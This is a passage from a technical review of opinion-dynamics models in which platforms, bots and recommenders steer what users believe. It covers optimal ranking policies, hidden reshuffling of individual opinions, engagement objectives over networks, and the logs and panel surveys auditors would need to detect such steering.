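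$$\frac{dy_1}{d\tau}=y_1y_2\,(0.08\,\Delta_{21}-0.12\,\Delta_{12}).$$

If the platform shows everything, the bracket is −0.04 and opinion 1 declines. Now suppose it hides half of the opinion-2 posts that supporters of opinion 1 would have seen, so that $\Delta_{12}=0.5$. The bracket becomes 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02, and opinion 1 grows. The ratio of the two shares changes exponentially at these rates, which gives the following shares for opinion 1:

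| Time | Nothing hidden | Half hidden in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 25 | 20% | 52% |
| 50 | 8% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 83% |

At the start, the platform hides only 12 per cent of all contacts. The posts people see are all genuine and no more persuasive than before.

The effect comes from the difference between the two directions. If the platform hid half of the opposing posts from both camps, the bracket would be −0.02, and opinion 1 would still decline, but half as fast. In this model, hiding opposing posts equally from both camps slows change, but hiding them from only one camp can reverse it.

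### The platform's best rule

Gezha and Kozitsin let the platform vary every Δ over time, between a floor Δmin and a ceiling Δmax, to minimise

$$J=K\int_0^T\sum_a v_a\,y_a\,d\tau+\sum_a v_a\,y_a(T).$$

The weight $v_a$ is larger for opinions the platform wants less, and K sets how much the path counts relative to the final state. Hiding posts carries no penalty. An optimal policy provably exists, though there may be more than one, because the permitted settings form a closed, bounded and convex set and each Δ enters the equations linearly.

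With two opinions, the optimal policy is to give supporters of the favoured opinion as few contacts as the floor allows and supporters of the other opinion as many as possible. The proof splits time into short steps, so that each Δ appears in exactly one term of the equation. Contacts seen by supporters of the favoured opinion can only reduce the number of supporters, and contacts seen by opponents can only increase it, so the platform can set each Δ separately.

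To follow this rule, a platform needs to know only who holds which opinion. It does not need the transition table or any information about bots. Most controllers in the broadcast models require far more information.

With the estimated table, one type of user, no bots and no ranking, the equation settles with 64 per cent holding opinion 1. If the platform favours opinion 1 and shows that opinion's supporters only half of all posts, the figure rises to 81 per cent. If it favours opinion 2 and limits what opinion 2's supporters see in the same way, the figure falls to 42 per cent. These calculations assume that contacts cause every switch in the table. People also change their minds because of events, offline conversations or indecision, and hiding posts would not prevent those switches, so the true range is probably narrower.

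Gezha and Kozitsin extend the rule to any number of user types, but their proof omits a condition the extension needs, which is that converting one group must not drive another away from the opinion the platform promotes. If a large group reads only a small one and tends to adopt whatever opinion the small group rejects, the platform would do better to leave the small group unconverted. The rule holds when seeing an opinion makes people more likely to adopt it.

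### When another post fills the gap

In the model, a blocked contact leaves an empty slot. Gezha and Kozitsin acknowledge that a real user would see something else instead. This difference matters greatly in the invented example.

Supporters of opinion 1 originally see opinion 2 in 60 per cent of their slots. Hiding half of these posts leaves opinion 2 in 30 per cent of the slots and another 30 per cent empty. If the platform fills the empty slots by drawing again under the same rule, opinion 2 takes up 0.3/0.7, or 43 per cent, of what they see. Opinion 1 then loses 0.4 × 0.43 × 0.12 ≈ 0.021 per unit of time and gains 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.08 ≈ 0.019, so it continues to decline. To reverse the trend from this starting point, the platform must hide more than 56 per cent of the opposing posts if it refills the slots, or more than a third if it leaves them empty.

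The authors name two other simplifications. A real platform could probably block only a limited number of contacts in total, whereas the model limits each probability separately. The objective also leaves out engagement. This is a serious omission because, under the two-opinion rule, the platform shows as little as possible to the people whose opinion it favours, and a company paid for viewing time would lose revenue by doing so.

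### Depolarising a society or moving it to one end

With three or more opinions there is no such simple solution, and Gezha and Kozitsin turn to Pontryagin's maximum principle. It assigns each opinion a value λ, which measures how much one more holder of that opinion would help the objective from now until the end. At the final moment λ equals $-v_a$, and the earlier values follow by working backwards. The platform should show a post if it raises the expected value of the recipient's opinion:

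$$\sum_a\lambda_a\,p_{ija}>\lambda_i .$$

If the inequality is reversed, Δ goes to its floor.

For example, let the opinions be left, neutral and right, with weights 1, 0 and 1, so that the platform wants users to be neutral. At the final moment, the values of these opinions are −1, 0 and −1. In one of the paper's illustrative tables, a left-wing user who sees a neutral post becomes neutral with probability 0.2. This raises the expected value from −1 to −0.8, so the platform should show the post. A neutral user who sees a left-wing post moves left with probability 0.25 and right with probability 0.05. This lowers the expected value from 0 to −0.3, so the platform should hide the post.

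The numerical tests with three opinions started from a population divided between the extremes and used transition tables generated by Perplexity, a service based on language models. The computed policies only partly followed the two-opinion logic. Although the goal was symmetric between left and right, one policy mostly excluded right-wing opinions from contacts, and another did the same to left-wing ones. Depolarisation can therefore involve treating the two sides unequally.

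The tests with five opinions used a table calibrated on about 1.5 million users of an online network. In the depolarisation scenario, 30 per cent of people began at each extreme and 10 per cent in the centre. In the other scenario, 70 per cent began at the left end, nobody held either of the two right-hand positions, and the platform wanted everyone at the right end. Both policies largely followed the two-opinion rule, giving more contacts to people with unwanted opinions and fewer to people with the desired ones. In a further test, which used data that recorded gender, the platform moved people leftwards by hiding posts written by anyone to the right of the reader. It did this more for men, because women with left-leaning opinions were harder to influence in these data.

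Switching ranking off can leave opinions more divided than some forms of ranking do. In a simulation of 5,000 accounts, including 500 bots that promoted one extreme, the neutral share was lowest, at 38 per cent, with no ranking. It was higher both when the platform favoured contacts between accounts of the same type and when it favoured contacts between accounts with opposing opinions.

### Working through bots instead

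Someone without access to the ranking algorithm can still steer opinions through accounts that influence others but never change their own opinions. *Optimal control in opinion dynamics models* (Kozitsin, 2022) treats what these stubborn agents broadcast as the control and applies Pontryagin's principle. At any moment, all of them should broadcast the opinion that does most for the objective, unless several opinions are tied.

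He computed policies with a forward-backward sweep, the same kind of iteration Albi, Choi and colleagues used. The method can stop at a policy that meets Pontryagin's condition without being optimal, and the result sometimes depends on the initial guess.

For two opinions and one type of user, Gezha and Kozitsin (2025), in *Controlling opinions in the SCARDO-model of opinion dynamics with two-element opinion alphabet*, found an exact solution. There is either one optimal strategy or infinitely many. If there is one, all bots broadcast the same opinion and switch to the other at most once. In the simplest case, the condition in Gezha and Kozitsin's full paper amounts to broadcasting the favoured opinion 1 whenever

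$$y_1(\beta-\alpha)+y_2(\gamma-\delta)>0 .$$

Here a supporter of opinion 1 defects with probability α after a bot broadcasts opinion 1 and β after a bot broadcasts opinion 2. An opponent converts with probability γ after a bot broadcasts opinion 1 and δ after a bot broadcasts opinion 2. If both camps tend to follow what they see, β − α and γ − δ are both positive and the bots never switch. Switching makes sense only if one camp reacts against the message. With γ − δ = 0.02 and β − α = −0.02, the bots should promote opinion 1 while its supporters are a minority of real users and opinion 2 once they are a majority. At the threshold both messages have the same net effect, so the bots cannot send the population back across it and need to switch at most once.

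Bots are weaker than ranking in the invented example. If they make up 10 per cent of accounts, always broadcast opinion 1, and are as active and persuasive as real users, the share of real users with opinion 1 falls from 40 to 22 per cent and stays there. Bots would have to make up a third of all accounts to win over everyone. They also leave public posts that investigators can collect.

### Changing who is connected

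A platform also influences what people see by recommending friends. In *Optimizing the Social Network in the SCARDO Model*, Gezha, Sukharev and Kozitsin (2026) let the controller change the probability of a tie between any two types of user and show how to turn this into a ranking problem. The strength of a tie, scaled by the person's total contacts, and the ranking probability appear in the equations only as a product, so halving either has the same effect.

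The method fixes some permissible network and finds the range of ranking settings that covers everything the adjustable network could do. It then solves the ranking problem and looks for ties that reproduce the solution at each moment. Such ties may not exist, because ties depend only on types such as age or gender, while the ranking solution usually treats people of the same type differently according to their opinions. For example, a recommender that connects young people with old people cannot limit those connections to the young people who hold opinion 2. Where no exact match exists, the ranking solution still gives an upper limit on what network design could achieve. The paper does not test numerically how close a platform could come to that limit.

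### How well the equations predict a real network

Gezha and Kozitsin's equations agreed reasonably well with simulations of 5,000 accounts, but both made the same block-model assumptions about the network. Gezha, Gubanov and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Моделирование процессов формирования мнений* ("Modelling opinion formation processes"). They simulated SCARDO ten times on an artificial network of 2,000 people with strong communities, and ten times on a network of 27,861 users of the Russian platform VKontakte, with age as the type.

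The block-model equations matched the simulations better than equations that assume everyone meets everyone, but not fully. A model that sorts people by age treats two people of the same age as interchangeable, even though they can have very different friends. The test also covers only how well the averaged equations approximate the simulated individuals. Opinion changes were simulated even on the VKontakte network, so the test provides no evidence that real users follow the transition table.

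### What auditors would need to log

An auditor cannot detect this kind of steering from any single post, or from only a record of what users saw. Supporters of opinion 1 may see few posts from the other side because they follow few people who disagree with them. Gezha and Kozitsin note that it is hard to separate users' choices from the platform's mechanics.

Even with legal access to the platform's data, an auditor would therefore need a log of the posts eligible for each slot, including those the platform left out, and of whatever replaced them. The log should give the time, the version of the ranking rule, and the groups to which the reader and author belonged. It should also cover friend suggestions, since these can have the same effect. The auditor could then estimate the Δ for each direction between groups as the fraction of eligible posts that were shown. A small random sample of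 feeds with no ranking would provide a baseline.

The auditor would also need to measure users' opinions. Users' actions do not show these directly, an assumption Gubanov and Chkhartishvili (2024) make in *The influence of ranking algorithms, bots and content moderation on opinion formation*. An auditor who relied on the platform's own estimates would repeat its errors, so a separate survey of some users would be valuable.

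Small biases take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the platform shows 50 per cent of eligible posts in one direction and 48 per cent in the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap at the 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs about 10,000 eligible posts in each direction, and more if the posts are not independent. A gap this small can still matter if the two opinions are equally persuasive and people switch only after seeing the opposing view, because any lasting bias then eventually moves the whole population to one opinion. It matters much less if people also switch for other reasons. With the table estimated from the online network, hiding 5 per cent of all posts from supporters of opinion 1 raises their long-run share by only about 1.5 percentage points.

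A minimum visibility rule would limit the larger effects. In the invented example with empty slots, a platform that had to show at least 80 per cent of eligible posts in every direction could slow the decline of opinion 1 but not reverse it. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a real feed, which has room for only a tiny fraction of eligible posts. Limiting the difference between directions is more practical, though it would also rule out some of the unequal policies that Gezha and Kozitsin's calculations produced for depolarisation.

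## Personalised recommendations that change individuals but not the polls

A commercial feed usually shows each user whatever that user responds to, rather than steering the population towards a target opinion. It can therefore move different people's opinions in opposite directions. If those shifts balance, opinion polls can stay flat while many people change their minds.

### One user and two kinds of article

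Wilbert Rossi, Jan Willem Polderman and Paolo Frasca, in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, study the process for a single user. Every article takes a position p of either +1 or −1, and the user's opinion x lies somewhere between. After each recommendation it becomes

$$x(t+1)=\alpha x(0)+\beta x(t)+\gamma p(t),\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1,$$

where α is the strength of anchoring, β the weight of the current opinion and γ the weight of the article. The headline alone has this effect, whether or not the user clicks. The probability of a click is (1 + xp)/2, so someone at 0.3 clicks on 65 per cent of the articles at +1 and 35 per cent of those at −1. The recommender's reward is the number of clicks. It compares the two click rates so far, shows the more successful position with probability 1 − ε and shows the other with probability ε.

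Every headline has equal weight in forming the user's opinion, so the user's liking for agreeable news can bias that opinion only through the recommender. This makes the recommender's contribution easy to isolate.

Suppose a user starts at 0.3, with α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.7 and ε = 0.05. If the recommender settles on +1, the average article has position 0.9 and the user's opinion fluctuates around 0.6. If it settles on −1, the opinion fluctuates around −0.3. Articles chosen at random would have left it around 0.15. A few early clicks, which are partly luck, can therefore decide which side of the issue the user ends up on. Anchoring limits the role of luck. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, only users who start within 0.45 of neutral can end up on either side.

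More randomness in the feed also weakens the effect, but it reduces clicks. For a neutral user with α = γ, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.275 halves the eventual shift, from 0.45 to 0.225, and cuts the gain in click rate over a random feed from 20 percentage points to 5. Limiting polarisation this way would therefore be expensive for a company paid by the click.

If many of these users all started at 0, about half would end near 0.45 and half near −0.45. The mean would not move, but a poll that reported the whole distribution would show two peaks instead of one. Polls can miss more than this when the recommender can choose from more than two positions.

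### The same loop for a population

Nicolas Lanzetti, Florian Dörfler and Nicolò Pagan, in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, let a recommendation u take any value and apply the loop to a whole population. Each user's opinion follows

$$x(k+1)=\alpha x(0)+\beta x(k)+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,u(k).$$

All users have the same α and β but start from different opinions, and they do not influence one another. At the start and at every T-th step, the system explores by drawing a recommendation at random from a fixed distribution. At all other steps, it repeats each user's highest-reward past recommendation.

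Each new draw may or may not beat the old one, so for most values of T the number of possible histories grows too quickly to solve the problem. Lanzetti and his co-authors solve the two extreme cases.

If the system explores only at the start, each user receives one random recommendation for ever. The opinion then converges to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\,x(0)+\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\Big)u(0).$$

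With α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, a person who keeps getting the same recommendation settles at one third of their initial opinion plus two thirds of the recommendation. Someone who starts at 0.6 and keeps getting a recommendation of −0.3 moves to 0.42, then to 0.294, and eventually approaches 0.

Suppose that initial opinions and recommendations are independent and have the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The final variance is (1/9 + 4/9)σ², so the standard deviation falls to about 0.745σ. The paper measures the change in the distribution with a version of the Wasserstein distance that uses the root mean square of the movements instead of their average. For two normal distributions with the same mean, this distance is the difference between their standard deviations, here 0.255σ. Each individual moves by two thirds of the gap between u(0) and x(0). The root mean square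 of these movements is (2/3)√2σ, or about 0.94σ, which is nearly four times the change in the distribution.

As α approaches 0, users lose their attachment to their initial opinions and end up at whatever they were first shown. The distribution returns to exactly where it began. Individuals, however, have moved by √2σ ≈ 1.41σ, and their old opinions no longer predict their new ones at all. The same formulas give the following values for β = 0.7:

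| Anchoring α | Final standard deviation | Shift of the distribution | Shift of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 0 | 1.41σ |
| 0.05 | 0.850σ | 0.150σ | 1.18σ |
| 0.1 | 0.745σ | 0.255σ | 0.94σ |
| 0.2 | 0.745σ | 0.255σ | 0.47σ |
| 0.3 | σ | 0 | 0 |

The final distributions are identical with α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, although individuals moved twice as far in one population as in the other, so no poll, however large, could distinguish them.

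The changes in individuals stay hidden from polls only if recommendations have the same distribution as opinions. If their averages differ, the population's mean opinion moves two thirds of the way towards the average recommendation when α = 0.1, a shift that any decent poll would detect. A catalogue could plausibly match its audience's opinions where users write the posts themselves, but this is less plausible for a news service with a slant.

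This case also involves very little personalisation, because the system never compares one recommendation with another. A real platform would start with a better guess. If the first recommendation had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's initial opinion, individuals would move by 0.42σ instead of 0.94σ, but the distribution would move by only 0.05σ. Better matching therefore reduces the change in individuals and makes the remaining change harder to detect in a poll.

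### A new recommendation at every step

At the other extreme, the system explores at every step, so each user sees a stream of independent random recommendations. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, the opinion becomes one third of the starting opinion plus two thirds of a weighted average of everything the user has seen. The latest recommendation has weight 0.3 in that average, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on.

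A sum of many independent contributions tends towards a bell curve, even if each contribution can take only two extreme values. Here the average is only nearly Gaussian, because the central limit theorem requires every contribution to become negligible and the latest recommendation always keeps its 30 per cent weight. For β = 0.7 the average varies as much as an average of about six equally weighted recommendations, and for β = 0.9 as much as an average of 19, so it comes closer to a bell curve when people change slowly. The recommendations still determine the curve's centre and width. The part of each opinion that comes from anchoring keeps its original distribution, so the population as a whole looks Gaussian only if anchoring is weak or initial opinions were Gaussian.

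In the worked example, the final standard deviation is now 0.44σ. The distribution has moved by 0.56σ and individuals by 0.72σ, so most of the change would show up in a poll. But individuals' opinions never settle, even after the distribution has stopped changing. From then on, an individual's opinions at two dates far apart differ by about 0.40σ, although polls on those dates would agree.

### Where the discrepancy fades

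To study values of T between the extremes, Lanzetti and colleagues ran simulations with T from 1 to 21, opinions spread evenly from −2 to 2, and recommendations drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. With α = 0, the settings that changed individuals the most changed the distribution the least, and vice versa. This pattern was weaker at α = 0.1 and disappeared at α = 0.2.

The charts scale each measure by its own maximum, so they do not show how much larger the individual changes were. The formula for α = 0 with no later exploration gives an average individual movement of about 1.25, compared with 0.24 for the distribution.

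The simulations also show that the system can become stuck even when exploration is not rare. A new recommendation replaces the old one only if it is closer to the user's current opinion, which has been moving towards the old one. Without anchoring and with β = 0.7, repeating a recommendation for four steps shrinks the gap between it and the user's opinion to 24 per cent of its original size. If recommendations are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the chance that a random draw is closer equals the gap, so when a gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.12, the chance falls from 50 to 12 per cent. The reward is then high because the user's opinion has moved towards the recommendation, so it is not evidence that the system discovered what the user originally thought.

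### Is reshuffling a harm?

Reshuffling people's opinions may still be harmful even if the overall distribution stays the same. It does not affect anything that depends only on the distribution, such as the result of a national referendum, and people often change their minds anyway, with some glad that they did.

It can matter a great deal who holds an opinion. Suppose that 50 people are at high risk from a disease and 50 are at low risk, and that 40 of the first group and 20 of the second want a vaccine. If recommendations change this to 30 and 30, a poll finds 60 per cent support both times, but ten more people at high risk go without. It can also matter where people live. In three districts of equal size, a party with 60, 60 and 30 per cent of the vote wins two. With 45, 45 and 60 per cent it wins only one, although its overall share is still 50 per cent. In a summary of their paper for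 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pagan and Lanzetti (2024) give the example of the American presidential elections of 1960 and 1964. The Democrats won both, but gained western states such as California and lost southern ones such as Alabama. However, only the winning party stayed the same, as the Democratic share of the vote rose from about 50 to 61 per cent.

When α is 0, a poll taken after reshuffling looks like the original one but reflects only the system's random draws, not users' earlier beliefs. A platform that can move individuals by 1.41σ in random directions could also move them all in one direction by changing its catalogue, so measures of a platform's power over its users, such as performative power, cannot rely on aggregate change alone.

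### Adding peers, influencers and a larger catalogue

The reshuffling result comes from a model without peer influence. The stated reason for leaving it out is that users of a platform affect one another mainly through the recommender. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds a social network to a similar update rule, which treats users who don't influence one another directly as the special case of a network with no ties.

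If each user in the worked example gives a weight of 0.1 to the population's average opinion and only 0.1 to the recommendation, the final standard deviation falls to 0.47σ, so the distribution moves by 0.53σ and individuals by 0.75σ. Peers pull everybody towards the middle, and a poll can detect this narrowing. If people listen mostly to those who already agree with them, the narrowing is weaker and a poll misses more of the reshuffling.

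*Modeling communication asymmetry and content personalization in online social networks* (Galante, Vassio and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random recommendations with posts from a few influencers whose opinions never change. The platform shows a post to a user with a probability that falls with the distance between the user's and the influencer's opinions and rises with the influencer's popularity. The user then likes the post with a probability that also falls with this distance. Only a liked post changes the user's opinion, and each like makes the influencer more popular, so their later posts reach more people. In the limit of many users, a Fokker-Planck equation describes the joint distribution of opinions and anchors.

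Their main simulations have two influencers, at 0 and 1, and users who mostly start near the middle. When both influencers post mainly on the same topic and the platform hardly personalises, the distribution barely moves, as in the result of Lanzetti and his colleagues, but for a different reason. A user at 0.6 likes 60 per cent of the posts from the influencer at 1 and 40 per cent of those from the influencer at 0, so the posts that have any effect average 0.6, the user's existing position. The opposing pulls cancel within each person, and individual opinions only fluctuate slightly. Polls can therefore stay flat whether individuals change a great deal or hardly at all.

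Sharp personalisation changes the overall distribution of opinions. When the influencers shared a main topic, two echo chambers formed, though Galante and colleagues expect one influencer to win in the very long run. When their main topics differed, one influencer took over in eight of ten runs, and the other two had not settled after 100,000 posts.

Posting more often gives an influencer a further advantage. In a test where every user was anchored at 0.4 and the influencer at 1 wrote 70 per cent of the posts, the fluid-limit formula puts the average opinion at 0.48 without personalisation. Under sharp personalisation, users stop seeing the rival's posts and the average rises to 0.57. Polls would show either change. The authors also matched their model to the Facebook popularity of two Italian politicians during the government crisis of 2019, but they had to choose a distribution of opinions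 that produced the match, and they had no data on how individual users' opinions changed.

Davidson and Ye found that the outcome also depends on how many stances the recommender's catalogue contains. With two stances at opposite extremes, the population polarised. With three to nine, one item tended to go viral and draw opinions together, most effectively when a neutral item was available. With 11 or more, the distribution changed little, which they describe as consistent with the findings of Lanzetti and his colleagues.

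The agreement may be superficial. Davidson and Ye explain their result by saying that a large catalogue lets each user receive content close to their initial opinion. If so, individuals should have moved little too. Their measures cannot show whether individuals moved, because they report how far opinions lie from the mean and from neutral, and both figures would stay the same if everyone on one side swapped places with their mirror image on the other.

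Large hidden changes therefore seem to require weak anchoring, weak peer pressure, a catalogue that mirrors the population and a recommender that repeats its recommendations. Each condition is possible, but the experiments that support anchoring are evidence against the largest changes, at least for opinions people already hold. Pagan and Lanzetti say that scarce empirical data limits their ability to validate the findings.

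### What polls miss and panels can detect

Repeated cross-sectional polls, which draw a new sample each time, often report only averages. In the worked example with α = 0.1, the mean stays constant, but two polls of 1,000 people would easily detect the drop in standard deviation from σ to 0.745σ. Publishing the full distribution would therefore be an easy improvement, but it wouldn't help when α is close to 0, because there would be no detectable change in the distribution.

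In the same example, a panel survey would find a correlation of only 0.45 between each person's first and last opinions. A low correlation alone doesn't show that the recommender changed people's opinions, because people also answer inconsistently and change their minds in response to events. If each answer contains an independent error of 0.3σ, the survey would show individual changes of 0.42σ even if nobody's opinion had changed.

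Researchers could deal with this by randomly assigning some panel members to a comparison group whose feed has no personalised recommendations, and questioning everyone before and after. Suppose that ordinary events move people by 0.3σ, on top of the same errors. The observed changes would then be about 1.08σ with the recommender and 0.52σ without it. If the causes are independent, the square root of the difference between the squares of these changes gives the recommender's own effect, 0.94σ.

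The usual analysis of such an experiment compares average changes in opinion, which are zero in both groups, so it would miss the effect. Researchers have to compare how much individual changes vary, or how well old opinions predict new ones. Peer influence complicates the comparison because people with the ordinary feed may talk to those without it.

Recommendations that the platform draws at random for exploration are small experiments that offer another test. If the platform logs them, an auditor can combine the log with a panel survey. In the worked example, users whose first recommendation was one unit higher should end up with opinions two thirds of a unit higher on average, whatever they thought at the start. The log must mark which recommendations were random, because those chosen from past reactions already depend on the user's opinion.

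## When a platform optimises engagement over a network

A platform paid for engagement has no target opinion, but it can still gain by changing what users think. This is most likely where users share a feed or influence one another. Content that suits one user may not suit another, and the platform can reduce that mismatch by shifting users' opinions as well as by changing the content.

### One feed for a mixed audience

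*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) simulates networks of 20 users with anchored opinions between 0 and 1. At each step the recommender shows every user the same item, with position u, much as a television channel does. The paper argues that social media work similarly, because platforms pool similar users and give each pool the same items. Engagement falls as the squared distance between u and each user's opinion grows, so the recommender minimises the sum of these squared distances.

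They compared an averaging recommender with a planning recommender. The averaging recommender uses only current opinions and shows their average, which is the best item for that step. The planning recommender also uses the network and everyone's anchoring, and plans 50 steps ahead.

In 1,000 random networks, planning always produced slightly more engagement than averaging, and the two moved opinions by similar amounts. In the sparsest networks the average shift was 0.5 per cent, while the largest was 92.5 per cent with planning and 91.6 per cent with averaging. Shifts were much smaller in well-connected networks. These percentages are relative to where each opinion would have settled without a recommender, so a large percentage can be a small move on the opinion scale. For example, a move from 0.02 to just under 0.04 would count as a shift of over 90 per cent.

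Planning made more difference in a network of six with one radical, who holds opinion 0, never changes it and has no influence on the others. The other five start between 0.59 and 0.83 and are weakly anchored. Planning reduced the long-run mismatch by 57 per cent compared with averaging, and shifted opinions 24.9 per cent further on average.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Five moderates start at 0.7. Each gives 5 per cent weight to that starting opinion, 76 per cent to the other moderates and 19 per cent to the recommendation. Without a recommender they would stay at 0.7. The averaging recommender first shows 0.58, because the radical pulls the average down. The moderates move towards it, which lowers the average again, and they end at 0.43. The planning recommender settles on 0.12 and brings them down to 0.24. Neither recommender favours the radical's view, but he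 will not move, so a single item can suit everyone better only if the others move closer to him. Total mismatch is 0.153 with the averaging recommender and 0.087 with the planning one.

The harm in this example comes from too little personalisation. If the platform showed each user an item at their own opinion, the mismatch would be zero and the moderates would stay at 0.7.

Sprenger and colleagues also calculate how far any recommender could move such a network. Always showing 0 gives the lowest opinions a recommender can sustain, and always showing 1 gives the highest. For the five moderates, the range is 0.15 to 0.94. An auditor could calculate this range without knowing the platform's objective, but would need good estimates of anchoring and of who listens to whom.

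### What goes into the objective

Simone Mariano and Paolo Frasca let the platform choose a separate recommendation for each user and topic. Frasca was also one of the authors of the single-user model. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, add up one reward and several penalties over an unlimited period. For one user with opinion x and recommendation u, the terms to minimise are:

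| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | $-e\,xu$ | Rewards agreement, especially at the extremes |
| Polarisation | $w_P\,x^2$ | Penalises distance from neutral |
| Deviation | $w_D\,(x-x_{eq})^2$ | Penalises distance from the opinion the user would hold without recommendations |
| Exposure | $w_E\,u^2$ | Penalises strong recommendations |
| Mismatch | $w_C\,(u-x)^2$ | Penalises recommendations far from the user's current opinion |

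With several users there is one more penalty, on differences between the recommendations that neighbours receive.

Sprenger and colleagues' measure treats a perfect match as equally good anywhere on the scale, but the engagement term here is the product xu, so a perfect match at 0.9 earns about 20 times as much as one at 0.2. The platform therefore gains by having users with strong opinions. The polarisation term is also unusual because it can be large without any disagreement. On a scale from −1 to 1, a population that agreed unanimously on 1 would incur the largest penalty.

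Opinions change continuously. Each user moves towards their neighbours, towards an inner belief and towards the recommendation, and opinions on related topics can influence one another. For one user and one topic this reduces to

$$x'=a(x^\circ-x)+(u-x),$$

where x° is the inner belief and a is the strength of anchoring.

### When the problem is well posed

The problem is well posed if a best policy exists and keeps opinions stable. Mariano and Frasca guarantee this by requiring the quadratic part of the cost at each moment, the stage cost, to be positive definite, which means positive unless x and u are both zero. If all four penalties have weight 1, the quadratic part is

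$$3x^2-(e+2)xu+2u^2 .$$

For a given x, the platform does best at this moment with u = (e + 2)x/4, which leaves a cost of

$$\Big[3-\frac{(e+2)^2}{8}\Big]x^2 .$$

This is positive only if (e + 2)² < 24, so the engagement weight e must be below 2√6 − 2, or about 2.9.

For a whole network, their sufficient condition is

$$w_D+w_P+w_C>\frac{(e+2w_C)^2}{4(w_E+w_C)},$$

with the largest engagement and mismatch weights of any user in the numerator of the fraction and the smallest weights everywhere else. The mismatch weight appears on both sides because that penalty also makes it cheaper to recommend what the user already thinks.

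With penalty weights of 1, the limit on e is 2.9. Doubling the polarisation penalty raises it to about 3.7, and doubling the exposure penalty raises it to 4. The mismatch penalty barely helps. Mariano and Frasca's conference paper, *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), leaves it out, and the limit is then about 2.83. Increasing the mismatch penalty can never raise the limit above 3, because it does not stop opinions and recommendations from drifting together.

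Above 2.9, stability is no longer guaranteed, but opinions may still be stable. Suppose the inner belief is neutral and a = 1. To hold the user at some opinion x, the platform must keep recommending 2x, and the stage cost is then (7 − 2e)x². With e = 3.2 the platform can gain briefly, but the stage cost of holding the opinion away from neutral is still positive. The best policy recommends about 1.45 times the user's current opinion, and the opinion still halves every 1.3 time units. The stage cost of holding an opinion becomes negative only when e exceeds 3.5. The platform can then keep gaining indefinitely by holding the user at a strong opinion, so the total gain has no upper limit and no best policy exists.

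Nor does meeting the condition mean that the platform leaves people alone. If the same user's inner belief is 0.5, the best policy eventually brings the opinion to these values:

| Engagement weight e | Long-run opinion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.69 |

All four cases are well posed. With no reward for engagement, the polarisation penalty moves the user towards neutral, but with e = 2.5 the platform considerably strengthens the user's opinion. The condition is therefore a check on the objective's mathematics, and a platform that satisfies it may still have a large influence on the user's opinion.

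### An optimal policy with runaway opinions

One of Mariano and Frasca's examples has a single user with two linked topics, neutral inner beliefs and a = 1. Suppose the engagement weight is 5, the exposure weight is 1, the polarisation and deviation weights add up to 6.25, and there is no mismatch penalty. The stage cost is then

$$6.25|x|^2-5\,x\cdot u+|u|^2=|u-2.5x|^2 .$$

It can never be negative, and it is zero whenever the platform recommends 2.5 times the user's current opinion, so that policy is optimal however strong the opinion becomes. If each topic affects the other with strength 0.25 and the user starts at 0.1 on both, the two opinions grow at rate 0.75. They reach 0.95 after three time units and keep growing without limit. Without the link between topics, they would still grow, but at rate 0.5.

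The outcome changes abruptly at this boundary. If the polarisation and deviation weights add up to 6.5 instead, the best policy returns the same opinions to neutral at rate 0.9. This happens because, over an unlimited period, even a tiny penalty on a growing opinion eventually outweighs everything else. A platform that planned only until its next quarterly results would have much less reason to limit that growth.

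In another example, ten users all influence one another. The differences between their opinions on one topic stabilise, while their average opinion on it grows at rate 0.5. An audit that measured only disagreement would miss this growth. The penalty on differences between neighbours' recommendations would not prevent it either, because that penalty is zero when everyone receives the same item.

Sometimes no optimal policy exists. In another of their examples, the platform can improve any policy by letting opinions return to neutral more slowly, but it loses all of the gain if it stops them from returning.

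These examples assume that opinions and recommendations can take any value. On a real scale, which has limits, runaway growth would stop at one extreme, which would be no better for the user.

### Penalising polarisation with only clicks to go on

Mariano and Frasca's platform knows every user's opinion. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, designed a recommender that observes only clicks. Online feedback optimisation adjusts a running system in small steps, using measured responses in place of a full model. Their recommender maximises expected clicks minus γ times a measure of polarisation, which penalises opinions outside a chosen moderate range. It repeats four steps:

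1. It shows each user content with a fixed position until opinions have roughly settled, and records the click rates.

2. One neural network estimates opinions from the click rates and positions. Another estimates how clicks depend on both opinion and position.

3. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates from noisy measurements, estimates how much each recommendation changes every user's opinion, including those of people who never saw it.

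4. The recommender moves each position slightly in the direction that most improves the objective. It adds a little random variation so that it can keep learning.

The Kalman filter lets the recommender account for how users influence each other. If a post makes one popular user's opinion more extreme and that user influences 50 others, a recommender that treats users separately counts one change in opinion instead of 51.

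The recommendations provably end up, on average, close to a point where small adjustments no longer help. How close depends on the estimation errors and the random variation. In simulations, the design significantly reduced polarisation and kept engagement high. However, the neural networks first need training data that pair clicks with opinions, so a real platform would probably have to survey some users before it could rely on clicks.

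A point where small adjustments no longer help is also not always the best one. Suppose a user clicks with probability (1 + xp)/2, as in the single-user loop, and settles halfway between the position shown, p, and an outside influence of 0.2. If the polarisation penalty is γx², the best choices are:

| γ | Position shown | User's opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |
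| 0.6 | −1 | −0.4 | 70% |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.05 | 51% |

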